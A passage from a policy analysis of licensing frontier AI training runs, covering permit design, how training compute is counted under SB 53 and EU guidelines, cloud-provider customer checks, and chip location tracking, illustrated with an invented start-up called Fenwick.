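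A permit for the developer would cost the agency and established companies less than a permit for each run. But officials would have to approve a company before knowing which models it will train, and a refusal would shut a newcomer out of every project at once. With a permit for each run, the agency could let Fenwick do a modest run first and use its record on that run to judge a larger one.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

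The most serious technical objection to a training permit is that officials must decide before there is a model to test. Fenwick can describe the model it hopes to build, but neither it nor the agency knows what the model will be able to do. Critics can argue that the agency would have to refuse nearly everyone or rely on guesswork and reputation. Even a finished model is hard to test. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even abilities in hacking and weapons development.

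Officials could approve a run in stages. Fenwick could train for a month, test the unfinished model, and continue only if the results were acceptable. The monthly tests for medium-concern systems in the Center's bill work roughly like this. Pausing for five days at each of three tests would leave chips idle for about 5 million chip-hours, or 17% of the run. The tests could also miss abilities that are hard to see until later phases of training bring them out. Investors may like staged approval even less than a single decision at the beginning, because officials would have several chances to refuse after Fenwick had spent much of its money.

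Fenwick could get some evidence of the full model's abilities in advance by training one version with 1% of the planned compute and another with 10%, testing both and projecting the results upward. That would take about ten more days on its 14,000 chips. The Center's bill would raise an applicant's score for a proven ability to forecast what a model can do. But a model's overall error rate is easier to predict from compute than any particular ability is, so the agency could have a good forecast of the error rate and still not know whether the full model could find a flaw in a bank's software.

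Fenwick has another source of evidence that the leaders lack, because other companies have already trained and released models of about the same size. If those models have been harmless, Fenwick's probably will be too, unless its methods are much better. The objection is therefore weaker against a newcomer who is catching up than against a run larger than any before it. But if models of that size have proved dangerous, the same reasoning counts against Fenwick.

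The agency could also judge the developer's precautions, which exist before the model does. Inspectors can check whether Fenwick protects its servers from thieves, whether it can shut down the run, and who has the authority to do so. The California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* relied on precautions of this kind. The Center's bill lists eight things for judging a training plan. Five are about conduct, such as the compute budget and the plan for halting, and three are about what the future model will be able to do and why that is safe.

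These checks can show whether a company would notice trouble and stop, but not whether its model will be safe, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous one. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permit that requires proof of safety in advance than against one that requires good precautions. If ControlAI's regulator demanded a complete safety case before training, few honest applicants could provide one, but a competent start-up could meet a fixed list of precautions, at some cost.

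The Center's bill combines precautions and forecasts into a single score and lets the agency decide later what score is enough. In thezvi's view, more of the criteria should be definite requirements, because otherwise a company has to assemble expensive resources and try to score well on everything without knowing whether it will get a permit. Fenwick's investors would have to commit money before they knew the passing score, and some of them would invest elsewhere.

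## What computation counts toward the threshold?

To determine whether it needs a permit under a 10^26 threshold, a developer has to know which computation counts. Building a model takes several kinds of computation, including experiments that the developer throws away, so two laws with the same threshold can cover different companies if their counting rules differ.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard way to measure training compute. The most detailed counting rule since then is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. The guidelines, which do not bind developers or courts, generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. *California SB 53* (2025) has a one-sentence rule that counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning,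 reinforcement learning or other "material modifications".

### From pretraining to failed experiments

Pretraining, the long main phase of training, counts under both. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic needs fewer chips but does not lower its total.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Both the attempts and the adjustments use compute. SB 53 names this phase, and the Commission's general rule covers it, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train separate scoring models.

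**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. If the original developer does it, the compute counts under both the EU rules and SB 53. If another company does it, the Commission generally treats that company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. SB 53 is less clear. Its total includes the original run, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a company adapting someone else's model probably doesn't inherit the original total. A permit law would have to be clearer. If the original run counted, every company that adapted a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would need a permit, however little compute it used itself.

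**Synthetic data** is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. But if the data is publicly accessible, none of that compute counts. SB 53 has no rule on synthetic data.

**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, "teacher" model. The Commission excludes the compute that trained the teacher, even if the same company trained both models, but a developer that builds a new model from existing parameters must add the compute that produced them. A developer that uses distillation would still have to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs if they are private, which is difficult when the teacher runs on someone else's servers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with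 Anthropic's Claude models for distillation. SB 53 does not mention distillation.

**Failed runs and experiments** mostly fall outside the Commission's total, which excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". By that reasoning, abandoned training runs would not count either. The Commission also excludes safety tests, so developers have no reason to skimp on them to stay below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't address experiments. Final runs took about 10 to 23% of the research computing budgets that Denain and Wu examined, so both rules probably leave out most of what developers spend on research computing. They leave out a smaller share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

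### One project, four totals

Suppose Fenwick, the invented start-up, scales back its plan and pretrains a model with one trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes about two.

Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. Fenwick uses an open model with two trillion parameters to generate six trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and keeps the best third. In reinforcement learning, Fenwick generates 2.5 trillion tokens with its own model and trains the model on all of them, which takes eight operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning uses another 100 billion tokens. Fenwick also uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and an abandoned run.

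| Part of the project | FLOP | Pretraining only | SB 53 | EU method | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 × 10^25 | No | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2.4 × 10^25 | No | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Experiments and abandoned run | 4.0 × 10^25 | No | Not mentioned | No | Counts |
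| **Total** | | **6.0 × 10^25** | **8.1 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** | **1.45 × 10^26** |

With a threshold of 10^26, Fenwick would need a permit under the EU's counting method but not under California's. (Both totals are far above the EU's actual threshold of 10^25.) The California total is uncertain because SB 53 lists what the count "shall include" without limiting it to that list, so a court could add the synthetic data.

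Fenwick could get back under the threshold without changing its model. If it published all the synthetic text, that part would no longer count under the EU method, and the total would fall to 8.1 × 10^25. It might not have to publish anything, because the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A reported figure of 8.1 × 10^25 would be within that margin even if the true total were about 1.05 × 10^26. A permit agency that allowed the same margin would have trouble proving that a developer near the threshold should have applied.

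The Commission expects developers to estimate their total before pretraining and keep monitoring it for as long as they work on the model, including after release. This works for a notification duty, because a developer whose total grows unexpectedly can send the notice when it finds out. But a permit has to come before training. If Fenwick kept improving its model after launch, it could cross 10^26 when the product was already on sale, and the law would have to specify whether Fenwick must stop the updates or withdraw the model.

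### Reasoning models and the GPT-5 puzzle

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, because the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining compute. They add that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also say outside companies fine-tune models so often that measuring the compute again each time would be impractical.

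The second reason soon weakened. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. With the new methods, they could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of refinement could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to refine.

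GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, its larger predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that scaling up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare while competitors were gaining on it, so it used a smaller model. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier generations, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

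Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A permit threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably have covered GPT-4.5, but could have missed GPT-5, the better model that followed. A rule that included experiments might have counted more compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

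Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for the new kind of reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, a phase that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would require larger total budgets. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but unless the company publishes a figure, outsiders can check the prediction only against estimates, which can span a wide range. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of a 10^26 threshold.

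If reinforcement learning grows to use about as much compute as pretraining, a rule that counts only pretraining could miss about half of a developer's training compute. That favours the broader count in SB 53 and the EU guidelines, even though it is harder to estimate before a run.

A company can build on an existing model without doing a large training run of its own. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The project used at most 368 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, and the final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000. If each B200 has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation, the final run used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6% of 10^26.

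On the team's own set of tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, the tests are weighted towards legal and tax work, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The $450,000 is also a small part of the total development cost, which the team estimates at about $40 million, and the approach depends on pretraining that someone else paid for. A permit rule could affect that first run, but once the parameters are public, a threshold on new compute does little to control what others make from them.

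### Computation after training

Running a model, known as inference, also takes computation. A developer can often get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as models above it this way. Its training compute would not change, so the developer would not need a permit.

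Adding inference to the total would not solve this. If Fenwick's model makes 100 attempts at one difficult problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about a four-millionth of the compute that counts under SB 53. But 50 billion ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 10^26 FLOP without making the model any more capable. Ord points out that a threshold that included inference would depend on both the model and how people use it. A permit agency could not know before training how people would use the model.

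More inference helps only up to a point. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times more inference. The loophole is therefore most useful to a developer whose model is already close to the threshold or nearly as capable as the leading models.

### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments were relying on a measure they did not understand well enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her argument is that inference can change how risky a model is without more training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also projects that a fixed threshold will cover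 more models every year.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose, since they would use it only to pick out models for a closer look. They concede that estimates of risk or tests of ability would track danger better, but regulators cannot easily get them before training. They also argue that compute is hard to game, since a developer that uses less will generally get a weaker model. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability, but Heim and Koessler expected this to happen gradually.

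The evidence since then supports Hooker on the last point. A roughly tenfold saving in pretraining within about a year is not gradual, and GPT-5 shows that a developer can get a better model with less compute. But Heim and Koessler's practical argument has held up better. Since Hooker's critique, lawmakers in California, New York and South Korea have adopted compute thresholds, usually alongside other criteria.

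How much the errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses a notification threshold, its developer fills in a form, but under a permit system the same mistake could delay the developer by months. Heim and Koessler would accept precautions based on compute alone if regulators could remove them once they proved unnecessary. An agency can lift a restriction on a finished model, but a newcomer cannot recover the time it spent waiting for approval. Their argument for using compute as a first filter therefore supports a permit only if the agency quickly approves applicants who turn out to pose little risk.

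### Other ways to decide who needs a permit

A law could look at the developer's size instead of the training run. SB 53 does this for its heavier duties. It counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's toward a $500 million limit, so a large company cannot avoid the limit by training through a small subsidiary. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue stays below it.

A limit on research spending would cover that start-up and still exempt many smaller companies. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over roughly comparable 12-month periods. Of the three, only OpenAI would exceed a limit of $1 billion a year. A spending limit would also avoid most arguments over counting, because spending on experiments, synthetic data and failed runs would all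 count. But companies rarely publish this spending, and MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs only because they were selling shares to the public.

Triggers of this kind would screen out fewer newcomers, but they would exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model. That undermines the case for a permit if its purpose is to control dangerous models. These triggers make more sense if the main aim is to supervise the companies with the most money and customers.

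Another option is to measure the cost of the run. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier bill describes a rule that would have applied from 2027 to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would cover slightly smaller runs than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would. Because the rule used average prices, a developer could not avoid it by getting a discount.

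Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring its danger. They would exempt large but weak models and could catch a strong model trained with little compute, such as Thomson. But there is nothing to test before the first training run. A permit agency could use the results to decide whether a developer may continue training or needs a permit for its next model. A newcomer would have to pay for the tests and might not know whether the rule applied to it until it had spent most of its money.

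The AI Act considers both compute and ability. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the developer can dispute this with test results or forecasts. The developer bears the burden of proof, cannot rely on its safeguards to rebut the presumption, and must meet its obligations while the Commission decides. A similar exemption from a permit could help companies like Fenwick that are well behind the leaders, provided the agency decided quickly enough to keep their chips from sitting idle.

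The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact. The effect on small entrants depends heavily on whether a law applies only to developers that meet all its criteria or to those that meet any one. If a permit law required both high compute and high revenue, most newcomers would be exempt. If either high compute or strong abilities were enough, a developer could stay below the compute threshold and find out after training that its model was covered, too late to apply for a permit to train it.

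By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than tests of a model's abilities do, so they may stay in the law even if they become worse indicators of danger.

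## Can cloud providers detect a training run that needs a permit?

A cloud provider can easily tell that a customer has rented enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Finding out whether the customer is doing such a run is harder, because providers do not normally look at their customers' code or data.

A permit agency would still need the providers' help, because most newcomers would train on rented chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that AI now takes so much computation that most developers cannot practically build and run their own data centres. Few companies rent out clusters of tens of thousands of connected chips. A customer who wants one usually must negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. The provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas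 a company that sells chips loses control of them.

Egan and Heim want cloud providers to run "know-your-customer" (KYC) checks modelled on US banking rules. Those rules require banks to verify who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report them.

### The rule that Washington proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed KYC checks for American cloud companies. The text, which appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would work in four steps:

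1. Before opening an account, the provider finds out whether the customer and its main owners are American. If any of them is foreign, it collects names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and verifies the person's identity.
2. If a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, the provider reports it to Commerce within 15 days. The report gives the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices.
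3. Foreign companies that resell the provider's capacity must do the same checks and send their reports to the provider, which passes them on. The provider must drop a reseller that does not fix its failings.
4. Commerce can order providers to restrict or refuse foreign customers, or whole countries, that use American clouds for cyberattacks.

The proposal left its most important definition to later, separate rules, in which Commerce would decide which technical features made a model reportable. The text specified only "at least tens of billions of parameters" and some dangerous abilities. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), the policy researcher Tim Fist noted that the proposal did not include the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110. A provider could not have known which runs to report until Commerce issued those rules.

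The rule also covered only foreign customers. If Fenwick were American and had only American owners, its provider would have had to confirm this but not report Fenwick's training run. Under the executive order, American developers were to report their own runs, and the proposal gave Commerce no way to compare those reports with the providers' records.

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) invited comments until 29 April 2024. No final rule appears to have followed by December 2026, and AGORA still lists it as a proposal. The duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The identity checks also rest on a January 2021 order, which Commerce's export bureau, BIS, still listed on its website in March 2025. Commerce could therefore probably finalize the identity checks, but the training reports would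 need a new legal basis.

The export rule of November 2026 requires a narrower check. According to Jones Day, suppliers of advanced chips must ask whether the customers of foreign data centres include companies from China or other restricted countries. The licence requirement starts at a combined speed equal to roughly 760 H100s, about 2% of the 32,000 needed to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters or owners, it would not alert an agency to a run by an American or European newcomer.

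### What a provider can see

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, but only those using a great deal of compute. The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and get warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. By the time a customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to know who owned the company and what it wanted the chips for, or end its access. The provider would also report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, such as those with unclear funding.

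Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Governing Through the Cloud* what cloud providers could do with the information they already have, partly by interviewing six providers. Providers need much of this information to bill customers and keep their equipment running.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | Yes | The largest run the customer could do |
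| Hours of use | Yes | An upper limit on the customer's compute |
| Power use | Often | How hard the chips are working |
| Traffic between servers, and to the internet | Often | Whether the chips are working together on one job |
| Activity inside each chip | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data and model design | No | What the customer is building |

A cloud provider cannot check whether a customer trained on biological data or ran a required safety test. Some newer chips have a secure area that could eventually let a customer prove a fact like these without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully tested these methods in commercial use.

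### A trigger in chip-hours

Suppose an agency tells providers to flag any customer who might be doing a run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 69 million H100-hours, but that would be a poor trigger. A developer that achieves 50% utilisation needs 56 million, so Egan and Heim's 80% warning would come just as the run ended. A developer that uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation needs 35 million, so even the 50% warning would come too late.

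The agency could set the trigger at 28 million H100-hours per customer in any 12-month period. A training run at the permit threshold would need that many hours if the chips ran nonstop at their top 16-bit speed, or at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Providers would lower the trigger for faster chips, to about 12 million hours for the B300 and 7 million for Rubin.

Any company that rents 3,200 H100s for a year would reach this trigger. The first four customers in the table below are invented, and the last is the Thomson Reuters project that retrained an open-weight model.

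| Customer | H100-hours, or the equivalent, in a year | Flagged? | Is any run above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick, doing its planned run on 14,000 B300s | 68 million | Yes | Yes |
| A company serving a popular chatbot on 5,000 H100s | 44 million | Yes, after about eight months | No |
| A laboratory that trains ten separate models with 10^25 FLOP each | 69 million | Yes | No |
| A developer with one final run of 10^25 FLOP, plus its experiments | 30 to 69 million | Yes | No |
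| Thomson Reuters, for its three-week final run | 0.4 million | No | No |

The fourth row uses Denain and Wu's range of 10 to 23% for the final run's share of research computing. A developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would still set off the alarm.

Egan and Heim expected in 2023 that false alarms would be rare, because almost every customer would be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. Their expectation is harder to rely on now. By Epoch AI's estimate, the 3,200 chips are about 0.02% of the world's AI computing capacity, and many companies with no plans to train a large model could rent that many to run one.

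The provider can use its other information to sort the flagged customers. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips working steadily on one job, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the internet. A chatbot service generally divides its chips into small groups that answer users separately, and its load rises and falls with demand. The provider could also ask customers to declare what they are doing and compare their answers with these patterns.

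Heim and colleagues describe software that sorted AI jobs by model type with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even if the software were equally good at recognising large training runs on real clouds, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 customers reach the trigger and five are training above the threshold. The software would probably flag all five, but it would also wrongly flag about five of the other 95, so about half of its alerts would be wrong.

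Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because chips do much the same work when a model attempts tasks as when it answers customers. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large pretraining runs and large-scale serving, but they wrote before reinforcement learning took up much of the training budget. A provider might now see a mixture of the two patterns and have to ask the customer to explain it.

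### Several clouds, resellers and private data centres

A provider sees only what happens on its own machines, so if a customer splits a run across several clouds, each provider may see too few chip-hours to flag it. Heim and colleagues reply that few providers have enough chips, and that spreading a run among them would be slow and awkward. They also note that each new generation of models has generally needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need many providers to stay below the threshold at each one. This argument is weaker for a newcomer whose run is only slightly above the threshold.

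Providers could compare records, but competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking US antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest that the antitrust authorities publish guidance or that Congress provide legal protection. The authorities have already said that companies can properly share information about cyber threats.

Resellers put another company between the provider and the developer. The 2024 proposal would have made the provider responsible for its foreign resellers' checks, but the provider would still have depended on what the resellers reported. The November export rule is stricter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A permit law could treat resellers the same way, which would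 give honest ones a reason to keep good records.

A customer may also lie about who it is. Fist says in Welch's article that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for false documents and shell companies. Since so few customers need this much compute, providers could investigate each one much more thoroughly than a bank investigates an ordinary account holder. Whether they would do so depends partly on enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

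Cloud checks are weakest when a developer owns its data centre or has a close partnership with the company that does. In either case, the data centre's owner profits if the model succeeds, so it doesn't have much reason to report a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, whistleblower protection and rules that keep providers independent of their customers. Many leading developers have such data centres or partnerships, while newcomers mostly rent from providers they have no close ties to. A permit system that relied on cloud checks alone would therefore subject newcomers to closer monitoring than the companies with the largest models. Chip tracking could cover some of this gap.

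### Privacy, cost and foreign competitors

Cloud providers often compete with their own customers. Fist asks whether a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company tracking what models it develops, as the 2024 proposal would have required. A rival can use even the size and date of a run to predict when a new product will appear. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already hold most of this data for billing, and that they could keep it to themselves unless they had good reason to suspect a violation. That would limit what the government learns, but customers would still have to trust their provider not to misuse the data.

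The cost of checking customers depends on how many the rule covers. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim, but they must check millions of ordinary customers. A cloud scheme with a high threshold would cover few customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars. The 2024 proposal was much broader, requiring identity checks on every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues report criticism that these broad checks would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American cloud providers' competitiveness.

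Some customers might move to a foreign cloud to avoid the checks. Fist thinks that in many cases they could find a substitute, and the US government would then be unable to monitor them or cut them off. Egan and Heim reply that American companies dominate the cloud market and that Washington could refuse to export chips to countries that do not adopt similar checks. They prefer to begin with diplomacy and warn that acting alone would weaken American providers over time. A newcomer's decision to move would also depend on the price and supply of chips abroad.

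### Checking a permit before the sale

Under a reporting rule, the government may learn about a training run too late to stop it. The 2024 proposal would have given providers 15 days to report a deal. A customer that started immediately on 32,000 H100s would have finished a sixth of its 90-day run by the deadline. Commerce could have asked for more information, but it could have restricted only customers involved in cyberattacks. Providers would have had 180 days to obey an order, twice as long as the run.

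The provider would check for a permit before giving the customer access to the chips. Fenwick would give its provider a permit number, and the provider would look it up in the agency's register to confirm the company's name, the dates and the maximum amount of compute. If there was no valid permit, the provider would refuse to supply a cluster for the run. Heim and colleagues describe a version of this check in which providers withhold compute until a developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. They also suggest that a provider could pause a run that exceeds its approved compute, so the agency would not have to rely on the developer to report the excess.

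The permit would cover a training run, but the provider would be selling chip time. A company may rent a cluster for three years, serve a chatbot on it for the first two, and then decide to train a large model. A check at the time of sale would miss this change, so the provider would have to keep monitoring the cluster.

False alarms would also do more harm. Wrongly reporting the chatbot company gives an official an unnecessary form to read, but refusing to supply its chips cuts off service to its customers. The agency could reduce this problem by giving immediate access to companies that declare they are not training above the threshold, then checking the declarations later. The November export rule does something similar for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. These systems do not need a licence, but companies must report that they are using the exception,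 according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

The US government would probably need a new law to require permit checks for American customers. According to Heim and colleagues, the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply only to dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act does not set up continuing oversight. Even the November rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it explicit power over remote access, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

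A permit check would make it much harder for a renter to ignore the law, but it could lengthen the delay for honest applicants. If providers refused to reserve a cluster for a company without a permit, Fenwick would have to wait for the agency's decision and then join the queue for chips. The agency could avoid this by letting providers reserve chips while an application was pending and switch them on once the permit arrived. Fenwick might still have to pay for the chips while they sat idle.

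## Can chip tracking find training outside the cloud?

A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to report it, but it still has to get chips. By tracking chips, a permit agency could learn who has enough for a large training run and roughly where the chips are, but not what they are computing.

Most chip-tracking proposals aim to keep American chips out of China, so they cover chips sold abroad. A US permit agency would also have to find private data centres at home.

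### Four ways to keep track of a chip

Suppose Fenwick, the invented start-up, stops renting, buys 14,000 B300 chips and installs them in its own building. An agency could learn about them from a sales register, an inspection, a signed statement or a signal from the chips.

A sales register lists the buyer of every advanced chip. The agency would see Fenwick's order before the chips arrived and could ask what they were for. It could ignore small buyers, since even at top speed about 1,400 B300s would need a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The register stays accurate only if all of them report their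 sales, and it omits chips sold before it began.

An inspector can prove that the chips are in the building on the day of the visit and see whether a fast network connects them. The inspector doesn't need to check every serial number. If a tenth of Fenwick's chips had gone elsewhere, looking for 30 serial numbers chosen at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. But the visit has to be a surprise, or the owner can move equipment beforehand. Video inspections cost less, though the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a company could stage them or fake the video with AI.

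Company attestation is a signed statement about where the chips are. It costs almost nothing, but it proves only that someone has accepted legal responsibility for the claim. A company can also attest that it isn't training above the threshold, which sales records and location signals can't show. If the statement is false, prosecutors can use it against whoever signed it.

### How far away can the chip be?

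In the usual proposal for location signals, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km through the glass fibre that carries most internet traffic. Because the message must go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km through fibre, or 150 km at the full speed of light. A chip that answers after 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 750 km away.

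Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, and officials suspect that they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore would give these results:

| Answer arrives after | Farthest possible distance, through fibre | Farthest possible distance, at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
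| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is in Shenzhen, because internet routes are indirect and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. If the preparation takes 4 milliseconds, a chip in the next room looks as if it could be 400 km away. Officials would treat consistently slow answers as a reason to investigate.

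A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so interference can only enlarge the area where the chip might be, as Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The more serious weakness is the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which would let another machine answer in its place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

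The method also works badly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip responded in about a millisecond. A chip that is switched off or still in a warehouse does not respond.

Running the location verification system would be cheap by industry standards. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates that it would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The software update for the chips might cost less than $1 million.

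Delay measurements are less useful for finding Fenwick's building. A 2-millisecond reply places a chip within 300 km of the server, an area that could contain dozens of data centres. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area, but they would not show whether Fenwick's 14,000 chips were in one hall or in ten buildings across a city. The agency would need to get an address from a register and then visit the site.

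### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced American chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, led the sponsors who introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million on it through 2031.

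*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text at length, though Rehman has no legal training. Under that version, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one example. Infobae, a news site summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, adds that sworn company statements and location signals would also qualify. The law could therefore require anything from a continuous electronic check to a yearly form, depending on what Commerce chooses.

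Rehman criticises the word "periodic" because it doesn't require surprise inspections. The deadlines are also long:

- Within one year of enactment, Commerce must require a mechanism on exported chips.
- Within the same year, it must issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering.
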